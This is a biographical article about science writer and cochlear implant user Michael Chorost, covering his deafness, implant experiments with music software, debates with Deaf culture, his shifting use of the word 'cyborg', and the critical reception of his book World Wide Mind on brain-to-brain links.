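# Michael Chorost: science writer and cochlear implant user on joined minds and artificial intelligence

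## Education, hearing loss and working life

Michael Chorost (born December 26, 1964) is an American science writer and public speaker who writes and speaks about joining computers to human bodies and minds. He is deaf, and since 2001 he has heard through a cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into electrical pulses and sends them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. He wrote a memoir about the implant, *Rebuilt* (2005), a book on linking one brain to another, *World Wide Mind* (2011), and a 2016 essay for Slate arguing that an AI without feelings cannot threaten humanity. Reporters have sought him out mostly because of the implant. Chorost lists the New York Times (2005), The Economist (2008) and PBS NewsHour (2011) among the outlets that quoted him, and National Geographic interviewed him in 2015 about technology inside the body. He could speak about such devices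 from experience, and he had been programming since seventh grade. But he trained in literature and rhetoric and is not a neuroscientist or an AI researcher. His forecasts in those fields are based on reading and interviews.

### Schooling and first jobs

Chorost was born in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with severe hearing loss, after his mother caught rubella during an epidemic while pregnant with him. He did not learn to talk until he got hearing aids at three and a half, according to Simon & Schuster, his publisher. With the aids, he could attend an ordinary school, use the telephone and listen to the radio. Nobody taught him sign language. He heard only vague rumbles in his right ear, so he did nearly all his listening with the left.

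Chorost (2005) argues in *Book Excerpt from Rebuilt* that his hearing aids could not supply everything that other children pick up by overhearing. He was in high school before he found out that people went to parties on weekends. He turned to computers instead, writing blackjack and tic-tac-toe programs for a Texas Instruments calculator and learning four programming languages over the years.

He earned a B.A. in English at Brown University in 1987, then a master's in Shakespearean drama and, in 2000, a Ph.D. at the University of Texas at Austin. Published accounts disagree about the field of the doctorate. East Bay Express' *Hi, I’m Bionic*, a newspaper profile from about 2005, gives it as English. NOUFORS's *Dr Michael M Chorost Ph.D*, a web profile, gives it as Renaissance literature and the philosophy of language. Chorost's own website gives it as rhetoric and composition, which his dissertation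 on how students write supports. The Renaissance version probably comes from his master's work on drama.

For his dissertation, Chorost wrote about twenty thousand lines of code for an award-winning Web-based program that let students in his literature and composition classes work on projects together outside the classroom. He concluded from this work that computers can connect people if they are used in a setting that is already social, such as a class. Without that setting, he later wrote, they were machines "whose main outputs were logic and loneliness." By the time he was finishing the dissertation, he had become disillusioned with computers, partly because years of online dating had been unsuccessful.

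After graduating, he worked briefly at Scient, a dot-com in San Francisco, and then spent four and a half years on education research at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Counting from 2000, these jobs would have lasted until about 2005, the year *Rebuilt* came out. In a magazine article that year, he wrote that he was a technical writer in Silicon Valley when he went deaf. In the memoir, he interviews people and devises surveys, which sounds more like the research job.

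### The loss of his hearing and the two implants

On July 7, 2001, Chorost, then thirty-six, flew to Reno, Nevada, to interview people around Lake Tahoe for a study of the region's social problems. At about 10:30 in the morning, as he waited for a rental car, the traffic began to sound fuzzy and far away. He blamed the batteries in his hearing aids and changed them twice. He drove to Tahoe, bought three more sets at a drugstore and tried every combination of battery, tube and earmold. Then he decided it must be earwax and went to an emergency room.

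There he started interviewing the nurse for his study, and noticed that he was catching less of her speech than when he had walked in. The doctor saw no fluid, redness or swelling, guessed that the cause was a virus in the inner ear, and prescribed steroids and antivirals. Chorost estimated that he went from hard of hearing to totally deaf in four hours. Four years later, in *My Bionic Quest for Boléro*, Chorost (2005) still gave the cause as unknown.

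Chorost was almost totally deaf. He still heard a little through his right ear, which helped him lip-read one person at a time, but he could not follow groups. He gave up his lead role on the Tahoe study and moved to background research and survey design. For hours on end, he heard sounds that weren't there, including rivers, jet engines and railroad bells. He told J. Weekly, a Jewish community newspaper, that he also heard orchestral music, "Ave Maria" and prayers from Hebrew school. One explanation at the time was that the hearing part of his brain, deprived of input, was making up its own, much as amputees feel a missing limb. The other was that his damaged inner ear was firing at random.

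Within about a week, a surgeon at Stanford Hospital proposed a cochlear implant, at a price of $50,000. Chorost had the operation on his left ear in early September 2001, and technicians activated the device on October 1, after the incision had healed for roughly a month. The first sentence he heard through it sounded like a string of buzzes but turned out to be "What did you have for breakfast?" He needed months of practice before he could use the telephone again. Some of his hearing ended up better than before. With the implants he could hear a ticking clock from twenty or thirty feet away, up from about five.

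Chorost's second implant, in his right ear, is usually dated to 2007. That fits the surgery, but he was only beginning to hear with it in January 2008, when he described his second session of adjustments in *A new side to lean on* (Chorost, 2008). He also described his first outing since the activation, to a noisy café in Palo Alto with two friends. After thirty years of near silence, he could not make out words with the right ear alone, but it helped him confirm what he heard with the left. If he heard an "s" in his left ear and something crisp in his right at the same instant, he could be surer that it was an "s". He took the right headpiece off to compare and lasted ten seconds without it. The first thing he understood with the right ear alone was a political advertisement about casino gaming laws.

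### How a cochlear implant works

In a hearing ear, sound travels down the ear canal and shakes the eardrum. Three small bones carry the vibration to the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral about an inch and a half inside the skull. Ripples in the fluid bend some 15,000 microscopic hairs, and each hair that moves sets off a nerve ending. When the hairs are gone, as Chorost's apparently were, the nerve has nothing to set it off. But the nerve itself is usually intact, and electricity can trigger it. The implant does this in five steps, given here as they worked in the model he received in 2001:

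1. A microphone in a small headpiece, which a magnet holds against the scalp, turns sound into an electrical current. The current runs down a wire to a processor on the belt.
2. The processor, a computer about the size of a pager, analyzes the sound, sorts it into bands of frequency (eight of them, in his first software) and produces a stream of ones and zeros.
3. The stream goes back up the wire to the headpiece, which transmits it by radio through the skin at about a million bits per second.
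4. Chips in the implanted part, under the scalp, receive the data and work out which electrodes should fire.
5. Sixteen electrodes coiled inside the cochlea switch on and off in rapid sequence. Their pulses set off the auditory nerve, which carries the signal to the brain.

The brain then has to learn what the signals mean, which is why the first sentence he heard sounded like noise. By 2013 he wore the outer electronics on his ear instead of his belt, but the system still followed the same steps. Much of the system is software, so an audiologist can adjust its settings or replace the program without another operation.

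A hearing aid only makes sound louder for the damaged ear, so it can help only people who still have some working hearing. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part. The surgery can also destroy any remaining hearing, so when Chorost was writing in 2005, regulators approved implants only for people whom hearing aids could not help. About 82,500 people worldwide had received an implant by 2004. NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, cautions that an implant does not restore normal hearing, but says it gives a deaf person "a useful representation of sounds" that can help them understand speech.

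All of this equipment is outside Chorost's brain. The surgeon hollowed out a shallow well in the bone of the skull, about the size of three stacked quarters, and set the receiver in it. Boucher (2006), in *The Cyborg*, a review in Brown's alumni magazine, correctly places it above and behind the left ear. A wire runs from the receiver through a tunnel in the bone to the cochlea, and the electrodes stop at the nerve endings in the inner ear. Profiles of Chorost sometimes misplace the implant, as Weintraub (2015) does in the National Geographic interview *How Technology in Our Bodies Will Make Us 'More Than Human'*, which describes it as "embedded in his brain."

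Chorost likes to say that he has a computer in his head, and he does, so it is easy to confuse his cochlear implant with the devices he imagines in his later book *World Wide Mind*. Those are brain-computer interfaces, which read or alter activity in the brain and connect it to a computer. His implant sends signals to a sensory nerve and reads nothing back. His experience of adapting to an artificial sense is some evidence of how well a brain can cope with strange input, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could pick a feeling out of one brain and reproduce it in another.

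When Kalb (2013), in *Q&A with Author Michael Chorost*, asked how far people and computers might merge, Chorost distinguished implants that replace a lost ability from implants meant to enhance a healthy body. He judged his own implant, which was of the first kind, to be low in risk and very high in reward, but thought enhancement carried risk with an unknown reward. He said that getting the implant had taught him how unpredictable the body is and left him wary of bold predictions. He would recommend a cochlear implant to deaf children and to deaf adults who had heard for most of their lives, but not to adults who had never used a spoken language, because by then it is usually too late for the brain to learn to hear one.

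### Writer, teacher and lecturer

Chorost began writing *Rebuilt* in the weeks after he went deaf, while taking heavy doses of steroids that made him cry in locked bathrooms. The book came out in 2005 and started his career as a freelance writer and speaker. It won the PEN/USA Book Award for Creative Nonfiction in 2006. He told J. Weekly that the implant "has let me become a writer."

In November 2005, Wired published his article about trying to hear Ravel's *Boléro* again. He has since written for New Scientist, Slate, Technology Review, the Chronicle of Higher Education, Smithsonian, the Washington Post and Astronomy Now, among others. Much of his early work related to his own hearing. He wrote about fully implantable hearing aids for Technology Review, in an article he dates to the winter of 2007. *Living in Stereo*, about his second implant, appeared in The Journal of Life Sciences in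 2008. It was already his sixth publication that year, as he noted on his blog (Chorost, 2008). He later covered a wider range of subjects. His news page lists "The Ascent of Life," on evolution, in New Scientist in January 2012, and "Waiting for the Bionic Man," on prosthetic arms, in Wired that April. By the summer of 2012 he was blogging steadily about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

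He also worked once in television, and credits himself with the screenplay for *The 22nd Century*, a pilot for a PBS science series. BU Today's *Innovation for the Next Century* (2007) describes the program, which aired on January 17, 2007, as a look at research that might let people communicate through computers and electrodes in their brains. Its director, Gino Del Guercio, gave it two virtual hosts, the novelist Aldous Huxley and an invented visitor from the future. PBS was trying out three pilots that month, and the winner would become a ten-part series. The article is about Del Guercio, who developed the show with students at Boston University, and does not mention Chorost, so it is hard to tell how many of the ideas were Chorost's. The episode was titled "World Wide Mind," the name Chorost gave his second book four years later.

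In 2008 he moved to Washington, D.C., as a visiting professor at Gallaudet University, where the common language is American Sign Language. Although deaf, he was learning to sign for the first time at forty-three, and by his own account he learned it badly. He had already taught at Duke, Texas and the University of San Francisco, for a total of fifteen years by his count in *Speaking & Interviews*. He has also sat on advisory boards for neuroscience research at Northwestern and Brown.

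Lecturing became a large part of his living. He says he has given more than 170 talks, at companies such as Google and IBM as well as at universities and the National Institutes of Health. One that he recommends to newcomers is "How to Put Your Brain on the Internet: Lessons from a Cyborg," which he gave at the Library of Congress on March 20, 2013. He had largely given up the word "cyborg" by then, but he admitted in *Why I Walked Away from the Word “Cyborg”* (Chorost, 2013), a post announcing the lecture, that he still used it "tactically" because it catches the eye.

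In 2016 Chorost founded the Washington chapter of Sister District, a group that supports Democratic candidates in other states. In his contribution to the 2021 collection *Modified: Living as a Cyborg*, he tried to connect that organizing with his life as an implant user, "perhaps not very successfully," as he put it. By October 2022 he was spending nearly all his writing time on a novel about contact with an alien intelligence.

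## Rebuilt and the attempt to hear Boléro again

*Rebuilt: How Becoming Part Computer Made Me More Human* appeared in June 2005, four years after Chorost went deaf. It is partly a coming-of-age story, with a good deal about dating, and partly an argument about perception. Chorost argues that the implant replaced his hearing with something else rather than restoring it. Engineers had written the rules for this substitute and could rewrite them, and he says that living under those rules made him "more human."

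### From the last phone call to the first software

The book opens at the Reno airport, where Chorost uses a courtesy phone in the noisy baggage claim to arrange a rental car without trouble. He calls this the last telephone call he would ever make with his natural ears, but he made another eight hours later, when he phoned for a cab from a deserted rental lot. He begged whoever answered to say only yes or no. He heard a long murmur with a hiss in it, took the hiss for part of a "yes," and hoped that the full answer was not "yes, but it will take an hour." He concluded that people are "not binary creatures," although the cochlear implant his doctors soon offered him worked entirely in ones and zeros.

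A few weeks later, his audiologist handed him an implant with its casing off. The prospect of surgery did not upset him much, but the circuit board did. He would hear only what the software passed on. A company's programmers would decide what that was and later revise their decisions, so his perception of the world would always be "the latest but never the final version."

After the buzzes of the first day, he had to learn to hear from an incomplete signal. In an NPR interview, KBIA's *'Rebuilt'* (2005), he compared this to reading text "with half of the letters whited out." He told Kalb that teapots sounded like foghorns and that paper rang like a bell when he rattled it. Some of this cleared up quickly. Women's voices already sounded higher than men's again the day after activation, Scully notes in *Rebuilt*, a 2006 review for the journal Metapsychology. Scully attributes this to Chorost's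 brain making the voices match how he knew men and women were supposed to sound.

Chorost's brain could not fully adapt to the implant because the software kept changing. Thayer (2013) reports in *Beyond Cyborg Metapathography in Michael Chorost's Rebuilt to World Wide Mind* that he began with CIS (Continuous Interleaved Sampling), which pulses the electrodes in turn, and then tried SAS (Simultaneous Analog Stimulation), which drives them together with a continuous current. A program called Hi-Res followed in June 2002. His own voice sounded squeakier or hollower depending on the software. When he could switch between two programs, he wanted to know which was right but had no way to find out. The philosopher David Hume had argued in 1740 that the senses give people only interpretations of reality, but Chorost complained that Hume "didn't have to live his theories." He eventually stopped expecting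 the implant to feel like hearing and treated it as a tool for doing something equivalent.

The "more human" in the subtitle comes from this experience. In a passage that Thayer quotes, Chorost says he was constantly aware that "my perception of the universe was provisional, the result of human decisions." Years before, as a doctoral student at Duke, he had failed to answer the oral-exam question "What is representation?" In *Rebuilt* he answers that it is "the act of creating an interpretation of an otherwise unknowable reality."

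Chorost had better grounds than most people for believing this, since he could change how the world sounded by turning a dial. The step from there to "more human" is weaker. Knowing that the senses interpret the world is a good reason for modesty, but it is hard to see why it would make anyone more human rather than just better informed. Elsewhere in the book, and in his interview with East Bay Express, he said only "differently human," which his evidence does support.

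### Award and reviews

*Rebuilt* won the 2006 PEN/USA award and, according to Simon & Schuster, was also optioned for film. On the book's page on his website, Chorost quotes the LA Times reviewer's suggestion that it might be the first of a new genre, "the cyborg memoir." The Publishers Weekly reviewer called it a "beautifully written debut" in 2005 and discussed its main point, that Chorost's hearing "wasn't restored; it was replaced."

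The 2006 paperback has a new subtitle, *My Journey Back to the Hearing World*. Scully's review begins by calling it wrong, because Chorost spends most of the book explaining that he could not go back. Scully suspected that someone had thought human-computer hybrids would put buyers off. Scully praised the book's account of how a brain adapts, but wrote that not everyone will accept Chorost's analysis of his predicament or be as gripped as Chorost was by the "ups and downs (mostly downs) of his love life."

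### Why an implant handles music badly

In *Rebuilt*, Chorost claims that new software can improve an implant user's hearing without surgery. His best evidence came in June 2005, the month the book was published, too late to include. He described it that November in his *Wired* article about *Boléro*.

The software divides sound into frequency bands, or channels, and every note within a channel sounds the same to the user. Chorost started with eight channels, while a normal ear has the equivalent of about 3,500. Eight are enough for speech, which does not vary much in pitch, but far too few for melody. The lowest channel ran from 250 hertz, about middle C, to 494 hertz, close to the B above it. He could hardly tell apart the eleven notes in between.

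The software passed on no sound below 250 hertz. Engineers had left out the low frequencies because the rumble of air conditioners and engines falls in that range and makes speech harder to follow. Stretching the same few channels over a wider range would also have made each one coarser. But music gets much of its richness from low notes. A guitar's lowest string vibrates at 83 hertz, and when Chorost plucked one, he heard only its harmonics, the higher frequencies from parts of the string vibrating faster than the whole.

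Ravel's *Boléro*, first performed in 1928, is difficult for a listener with these limits. A flute plays a theme over a snare drum, and the orchestra repeats the theme seventeen times in about fifteen minutes, adding instruments and growing louder. The tune and rhythm stay much the same, so the interest comes from the changing instruments. Chorost could hear the drums well, but the flutes and soprano saxophones sounded as if they had pillows over them, and the oboes and violins groaned. He had loved the piece since he was fifteen, partly because its structure was plain enough to follow through hearing aids. He had tested every new hearing aid on it and returned any that made it sound wrong.

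About a year after the operation, an engineer told Chorost that his implant was using perhaps five percent of its hardware capacity, ten at most. He resolved to use the rest. He already knew that software could bring some music back. Jewish Journal's *Hearing Loss Helps Writer Find Voice* (2005) retells a scene from *Rebuilt* in which he sings the first line of "Hatikvah," Israel's national anthem, just after an upgrade and stops, astonished at how good it sounds. He also had a social motive, because two women in a row had declined to date him over his inability to appreciate music. He complained to East Bay Express that they did not understand that he was "reprogrammable."

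### The listening tests

The Hi-Res upgrade of 2002 doubled the channels in Chorost's implant to sixteen. In theory, he could now distinguish notes five apart instead of eleven. In *Rebuilt* he compared the result to a television with its color dials randomly reset: "Chartreuse sky, aquamarine skin." *Boléro* sounded only slightly better, and he always got bored and turned it off within three or four minutes.

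At a conference in 2003, Chorost heard Jay Rubinstein, a surgeon and researcher at the University of Washington, say that music needs at least 100 channels to be pleasurable. A year later Rubinstein told him about a different approach, stochastic resonance, which adds noise to the signal. A neuron that has just fired goes dormant for a fraction of a second. An electrode sets off thousands of neurons at once, so thousands go dormant together and miss whatever comes next. Random electrical noise should stagger their firing, so that some are always ready.

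An audiologist at the University of Iowa gave him a processor loaded with this software. He heard a whoosh like an electric fan, which faded after about thirty seconds as his brain tuned it out. After that, everything sounded gritty, and his own voice seemed to whine. On quick tests he did slightly better in some ways and slightly worse in others. Back at the hotel, *Boléro* sounded "different, but not better." The audiologist told him that most brains take weeks or months to make sense of the added information and that she had chosen the settings by educated guess, so this was not a fair trial of the method.

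A week later he flew to the University of Texas at Dallas, where Philip Loizou's team was trying to give implant users more low notes by narrowing the low-frequency channels and widening the high ones. The software ran only on a desktop computer, so Chorost spent two and a half days wired to it in a windowless cubicle, judging which of two tones was lower, which version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" was easier to recognize, and whether a string of notes was a march or a waltz. Some of the low tones sounded rich and mellow. The team had promised to play him *Boléro* at the end, but the file would not play in Windows Media Player, and he had a plane to catch. On the flight home he listened to it with Hi-Res, which he described as "like eating cardboard."

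In June 2005 Chorost visited Advanced Bionics, the maker of his implant, in Los Angeles. Leo Litvak had spent three years there developing software for "virtual channels." Chorost still had only sixteen electrodes, but the software can split current between two neighboring electrodes so that it acts most strongly on the neurons between them. Changing the split moves the target, much as a sound engineer can make a voice seem to come from between two loudspeakers. The software creates seven targets in each of the fifteen gaps, or 105 in all, and the sixteen electrodes bring the total to 121.

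Chorost played *Boléro* from a CD, switching between Hi-Res and the new program every twenty or thirty seconds. The oboes d'amore sounded warmer with the new program. He was waiting for the soprano saxophones, which enter at 5:59, and the piccolos, which enter at 6:39. The saxophones were bright and clear with the new program but "an asthmatic whine" with Hi-Res. He went back to check, heard the same difference, and was in tears.

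Chorost was a single listener who badly wanted the software to work, knew the piece by heart, and turned the dial himself. His experience with voices after activation shows how much expectation can change what a person hears. But he had also wanted Hi-Res and the Iowa software to work, and he reported that they disappointed him. Tests a month later gave firmer evidence. With Hi-Res he could identify notes only if they were at least 70 hertz apart, and now 30 hertz was enough. Around middle C, where neighboring piano keys differ by about 16 hertz, that is an improvement from roughly four keys to two. The result fits Rubinstein's figure of 100 channels, but Chorost tried no number of channels between 16 and 121, so it cannot show where the threshold is.

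Jonathan Berger, the head of Stanford's music department, told Chorost that *Boléro* was a continuous crescendo with "no surprises," which made it an easy test in one respect. Chorost therefore advertised on craigslist for a "music geek" and found Tom Rettig, a San Francisco producer, who played him string quartets by Ravel and Philip Glass. Both sounded far better on 121 channels. But when Dulce Pontes began singing on "Canção do Mar," he heard white noise. Massed brass also confused him. In *Boléro*, the drums squeaked, and he still could not separate the instruments in the second half.

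He also found ordinary speech harder to understand than before, and staff at Advanced Bionics told him that others had said the same. Chorost ends the article by predicting that his friends' hearing will decline with age while his "will only get better," but his own tests do not support this, because the new software had improved music for him while making speech somewhat harder to understand.

### Implants and Deaf culture

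All of these experiments treat deafness as a shortfall that engineers should make up, a view many deaf people do not share. "Deaf" with a capital letter usually refers to a community with its own signed language, traditions and schools. In 1990 US regulators lowered the minimum age for an implant to two, and the next year the National Association of the Deaf published a position statement comparing implants to "cultural genocide." The worry, Scully explains, is that a deaf child whose hearing parents choose an implant is unlikely to learn sign in Deaf schools and clubs, as earlier generations did. A signing community could lose most of its newcomers this way without anyone intending to harm it.

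A Deaf writer in the magazine Guernica objects to the idea of a cure. The writer recalls a science class where the professor described research on a stem-cell treatment and "reduced deafness to a medical defect." The professor never mentioned that many Deaf people, including the writer, liked being Deaf and the "vivid three-dimensional language" that came with it.

In *Deaf Subjects*, which cites Chorost's memoir, the deaf scholar Brueggemann (2009) says that deaf people should worry about the threat implants pose to deaf identity, and points out that the Nazi doctors who killed disabled people, including deaf people, also thought they were improving lives. But deaf identity has survived hearing aids, eugenics and schools that taught only speech, and Brueggemann thinks it would take "far more than an implant" to end it. There is some evidence for this at Gallaudet, where the number of students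 arriving with implants was roughly doubling each year, so at least some young people with implants were still choosing a university where people sign.

The publicity for *Rebuilt* includes the question "Will cochlear implants destroy the signing deaf community?" In interviews, Chorost answered mainly for himself. He told NPR that he could have joined that community, but "I've always defined myself as a hearing person." He told Kalb that he had nothing against it, but that it was "a completely different world." That is a good enough reason for a man of thirty-six who had grown up speaking English. It does not answer the objection, which is mostly about small children whose parents decide for them, and Chorost recommends implants for children. He knew better than most people that implants do not provide normal hearing. Scully also asks how far the industry profits from letting frightened parents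 believe that their child will hear normally.

He learned more about signing after the book, when he taught at Gallaudet. He watched people talk across a busy street and through windows, and from a cafeteria railing he could get a sense of every conversation on the floor below. Hearing Like Me's *How deaf space and deaf gain inspire author Michael Chorost* (2019) reports a talk in which he discussed "Deaf gain," the idea that visual languages open up new possibilities for communication and for the design of buildings. Deafness, he said, "enables you to see things differently." He thus accepts the Deaf side's important point that deafness can be an advantage, but this does not settle what parents should do for a deaf two-year-old.

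### Adopting and dropping the word "cyborg"

In *Rebuilt*, Chorost returns to the original meaning of "cyborg," which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960 as short for "cybernetic organism." A cybernetic device monitors something and acts on what it detects, as a thermostat does. The implant qualified because its software continually worked out which nerve endings to trigger, whereas a pair of glasses would not. In *Don't Fear the Cyborg*, a review for the Arts Fuse, Blume describes Chorost's objection to *The Terminator*, whose killer Chorost considered just a robot with skin on top. "Cyborgs," he insisted, "are human beings." By the time of the NPR interview, he had settled on his own definition of being a cyborg, which was "having a body that is editable" by software.

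He took his model from Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg*, the source of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*. Caidin's hero, a test pilot with artificial limbs, is clumsy, resentful and furious with his doctors, and Chorost found him more useful than the unfeeling cyborgs of Hollywood. He had a harder time with Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto," an academic essay that uses the cyborg as a metaphor for escaping fixed oppositions and that had baffled him at Duke. Haraway's cyborg was "untied from all dependency," and he protested that he was the opposite. But he reread the essay shortly after his implant was activated and, as Thayer shows, drew the political lesson that someone who has heard the world through several programs has reason to distrust anyone who claims to hold the only true view of it.

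By his own count, Chorost used the word "cyborg" 157 times in *Rebuilt* and once in *World Wide Mind*. He explained why in the 2013 post for the Library of Congress. Before the operation, he had needed words and stories for what was about to happen to his body, and borrowed them from science fiction. After six years with the implant, he had his own. *Rebuilt* had also failed to change what other people meant by "cyborg." Novelists and theorists had filled the word with fantasies in the 1970s and 1980s, when, he wrote, there were no real cyborgs, although his own Wired article dates the first modern implants on the market to 1982. He now preferred plain terms such as "cochlear implant user," and thought "cyborg" belonged mostly to transhumanists, who hope to escape the limits of the body through technology.

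Thayer, writing the same year, read the change differently. He argues that Chorost was not rejecting the word in his second book, but had already established that he was a cyborg and avoided a loaded term to reach a wider audience. In both accounts, the word had too much baggage. But the title of Chorost's post, "Why I Walked Away from the Word 'Cyborg,'" is strong evidence that he did reject it, even though he kept using the word to draw people to his lectures.

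Chorost was only partly right about who would keep the word "cyborg". Kennedy (2025), a scholar who has been deaf since the age of two, uses it in the title of an essay on deafness, *Becoming Cyborg*. Earle (2026), in *Cyborg Maintenance*, uses it for disabled people who live with technology, and describes the largely hidden work of keeping body and equipment going. Earle argues that this work shows how much everyone depends on networks of care, a point close to Chorost's objection to Haraway in *Rebuilt*.

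## World Wide Mind and the novel about hive minds

In his second book, *World Wide Mind* (2011), Chorost proposes linking healthy brains to computers, and through the computers to one another, so that people could know directly what others see and feel. The book begins with his BlackBerry, an early smartphone, having stopped working. He missed his e-mail and being able to ask Google about whatever he passed on the street. He thought an implant could do the same job from inside the head, for feelings as well as facts. He admits that the idea is "very far from practical realization," but claims that a writer could by then describe such a link using existing technologies.

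### From wires in the blood to neurons that respond to light

After *Rebuilt*, Chorost wrote a proposal for a book about workshops he had attended on communication and touch, but decided it was too much about himself. Around that time he read Ramez Naam's *More Than Human*, which describes an idea of the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás. Doctors would feed thousands of very fine wires through the blood vessels until each reached a capillary in the brain, close enough to a few neurons to pick up their signals. Software would compare this activity with what the person said and did to identify which patterns went with which experiences. Pulses sent back along the wires could, in principle, change what the person experienced.

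Chorost was skeptical because the wires might tangle, cause blood clots or poke through the capillary walls. But Llinás had shown him that an extremely intimate connection to the brain was at least imaginable, and Chorost suspected that people wanted one. He noted that the average teenager was sending and receiving 2,272 text messages a month.

Chorost changed his mind about feasibility while working on an article for Wired about optogenetics, a method of genetically modifying neurons so that light can switch them on or off. A virus carries the new gene into the cells. As io9's *An Input/Output Device for the Brain* summarizes his article, a gene from algae makes neurons fire in blue light, and a gene from bacteria silences them in yellow light. Optogenetics is more precise than the electrodes in Chorost's ear, which set off whichever nerve cells are nearby. Researchers can choose which type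 of cell gets the gene, then turn those cells on or off and see what the animal does.

However, optogenetics is mainly a way of writing to the brain, and mind-to-mind communication also needs a way of reading from it. In his account of how he came to write the book, Chorost says that nanowires did not seem feasible to him. Yet in *Telempathy*, a review for New Scientist, the medical ethicist Clausen (2012) describes the finished scheme as needing both optogenetics and nanowires in the capillaries.

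### What one brain would send another

Chorost calls the result "telempathy," which means knowing through a device what another person sees, feels and thinks. His plainest example involves two friends with implants and a cat on the sidewalk, and *World Wide Mind Control* (Halpern, 2011) quotes it at length.

The first friend looks at the cat. Her implant detects activity in many of the neurons that make up her "invariant representation" of a cat, the pattern that becomes active for any cat, whatever its color or viewing angle. The implant then sends the three letters CAT to the second friend's implant, which activates her own representation of a cat. She then sees a memory of a cat that her own brain supplies.

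The second friend would know only that the first was seeing a cat. Chorost acknowledges that its breed, color, posture and behavior would be missing. If the first friend is looking at a gray stray with its back arched, the second might see the tabby she had as a child, asleep on a chair. Halpern, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, objects that a phone call or text message would also tell her that her friend was seeing a cat, along with what it looked like and why it was worth mentioning. The objection is a good one, since the implant adds only that nobody has to write the message and that it arrives as an image.

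Bouton (2011) retells a more exciting example of Chorost's in the New York Times review *Imagining a World of Total Connectedness, and Its Consequences*. Four police officers raid a drug den. Their captain, Vittorio, senses that the partner in the room to his left is calm and so has met no one. Then he feels a distant thump on his own chest, senses that Sarsen, the officer on his right, is shocked, and glimpses a metal barrel pointed at Sarsen. He works out where the gunman must be standing and fires through the wall.

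A text message would be useless here, so telempathy has an obvious purpose. But the scene demands much more of it than the cat example does. The cat method would show Vittorio a gun from his own memory, without showing him where the real one was pointing. Alarm might be easier to send, since it has fewer details to lose. Chorost seems to have seen part of the difficulty, because he leaves Vittorio to deduce the gunman's position.

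Chorost thought a "World Wide Mind" might emerge if very many people were connected in this way. In a video that IFTF's *Humanity + Machines + Internet* quotes, he defines it as humans and the internet acting together, and says the combination provides "the seed of an intelligence" that neither has alone. He expected people to keep their individuality. Kirkus Reviews' *World Wide Mind* reports that he compared them to a violinist, who contributes to an orchestra without being diminished by it.

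In Chorost's plan, Google would supply much of the shared memory. He compared its page rankings to connections between neurons, which grow stronger when the neurons fire together. A highly ranked page gets more visits, which raise its ranking further. Halpern answers that companies manipulate the rankings and that Google had been tailoring results to each user since 2009. Two people searching for the same thing could therefore get different answers, which is a serious defect in a shared memory.

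### Why the book includes workshops on touch

Chapters about neuroscience alternate with Chorost's account of the workshops, where strangers practiced talking, listening, hugging, massage and touching one another's faces. At first he worried that he had joined a cult. But the teachers let people sit out any exercise, and he was amazed to find that communication, boundaries and body language could be taught systematically. He went to seven workshops in all and became an assistant.

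He insists that these chapters are part of the argument, which the story and the science advance "tag-team." He starts with the danger of addiction, citing the psychiatrist John Ratey's view that each e-mail gives a small hit of dopamine that soon wears off and leaves the reader wanting another. An implant that delivered such hits constantly and without effort would, he writes, create "a savage compulsion." The workshops showed him the kind of contact that e-mail lacks. He concludes that engineers should design brain-to-brain links to carry bodily feeling and bring people back to their bodies, because a faster stream of messages would only worsen the addiction.

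Bouton sometimes found the connection between the two halves hard to see, and she found the workshop scenes often "cringe-inducing." The halves are connected, but the connection does not entirely help Chorost's argument. He became better at intimacy without any new device, by practicing in a room with other people. That is evidence that many people could do the same, which weakens the case for brain surgery.

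He also thought that the internet produced little empathy because it was not yet part of the body. Halpern prefers the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's explanation that anonymity lets people be cruel. The workshops don't show which explanation is right, because the people there were both physically present and not anonymous.

### Translation, genes and surgery

Copying even a perfect recording of one brain's firing patterns into another brain would probably produce nonsense. National Geographic's *Will We Ever Communicate Telepathically?* gives the example of opening a door. The neurons that encode the idea of a door are in the same general area in two people's brains, but not in exactly the same spot.

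Chorost's answer is to send the three letters of "cat." Each implant learns its own user's neural patterns and translates them into a common code, so the implants don't have to send the patterns themselves. This is sensible, and it explains why he gives up so much detail in that example. The method works best for things that both people already know and have a word for. A person who has never seen an okapi has no memory of one for the implant to activate. The method also still depends on language, because the implants are in effect exchanging words.

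The genetic step is a separate obstacle. PBS reported, in a story on using light to improve cochlear implants, that regulators had approved gene therapy for a rare form of blindness but that it was a long way off for most conditions. Tiny lights inside the body would also use a lot of power and give off heat. One researcher doubted that anyone would recommend the treatment in place of an ordinary cochlear implant. The treatment would be much harder to justify for people who were not deaf and only wanted to be closer to their friends.

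Chorost was more hopeful. According to Clausen, he presented optogenetics as an imminent treatment for Parkinson's disease with no side effects, and called this "low hanging fruit." Clausen thought this highly optimistic at best, and warned that patients were already disappointed when brain electrodes helped them less than they had hoped. Chorost also expected children to be early adopters. He argued that people would see the operation as routine if the devices developed as quickly as cochlear implants had. Clausen replied that surgeons accept the risks of cochlear implants because deaf patients benefit, and that no comparable benefit was in sight for healthy people. Chorost came close to agreeing two years later, when he told Kalb that enhancement carried risk with an unknown reward.

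Brain reading has improved a great deal since then. In the spring of 2011 it was news that a woman with electrodes over her brain's speech center could move a cursor by thinking of certain sounds. Kunz, Willett and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, worked with four people with severe paralysis and decoded sentences they only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got up to 74 percent of the words right. This is a real step toward Chorost's first stage, though the electrodes were in an area that controls movement, so they picked up silent speech and not the sight of a cat. Sending anything into a second brain is far less advanced. Air & Space's *Why Brain-to-Brain Communication Is No Longer Unthinkable* describes a 2015 experiment at the University of Washington in which a woman answered questions by looking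 at one of two lights, flashing 13 and 12 times a second. A computer identified the light from her brain waves, and for a "yes" it triggered a magnetic pulse that made a woman in another building see a flash. This is a basic form of brain-to-brain communication, limited to one yes or no at a time, and nothing close to telempathy exists.

### Reviews of World Wide Mind

In her warm but qualified review, Bouton called Chorost "a clear and concise science writer, but also a visionary." She was convinced that humans and machines would merge someday, though perhaps later than he expected. She also thought that the hazards, starting with privacy, were "almost countless," and that he had again confessed too much. Chorost's website quotes her praise and her doubt about his timing, but not her complaints.

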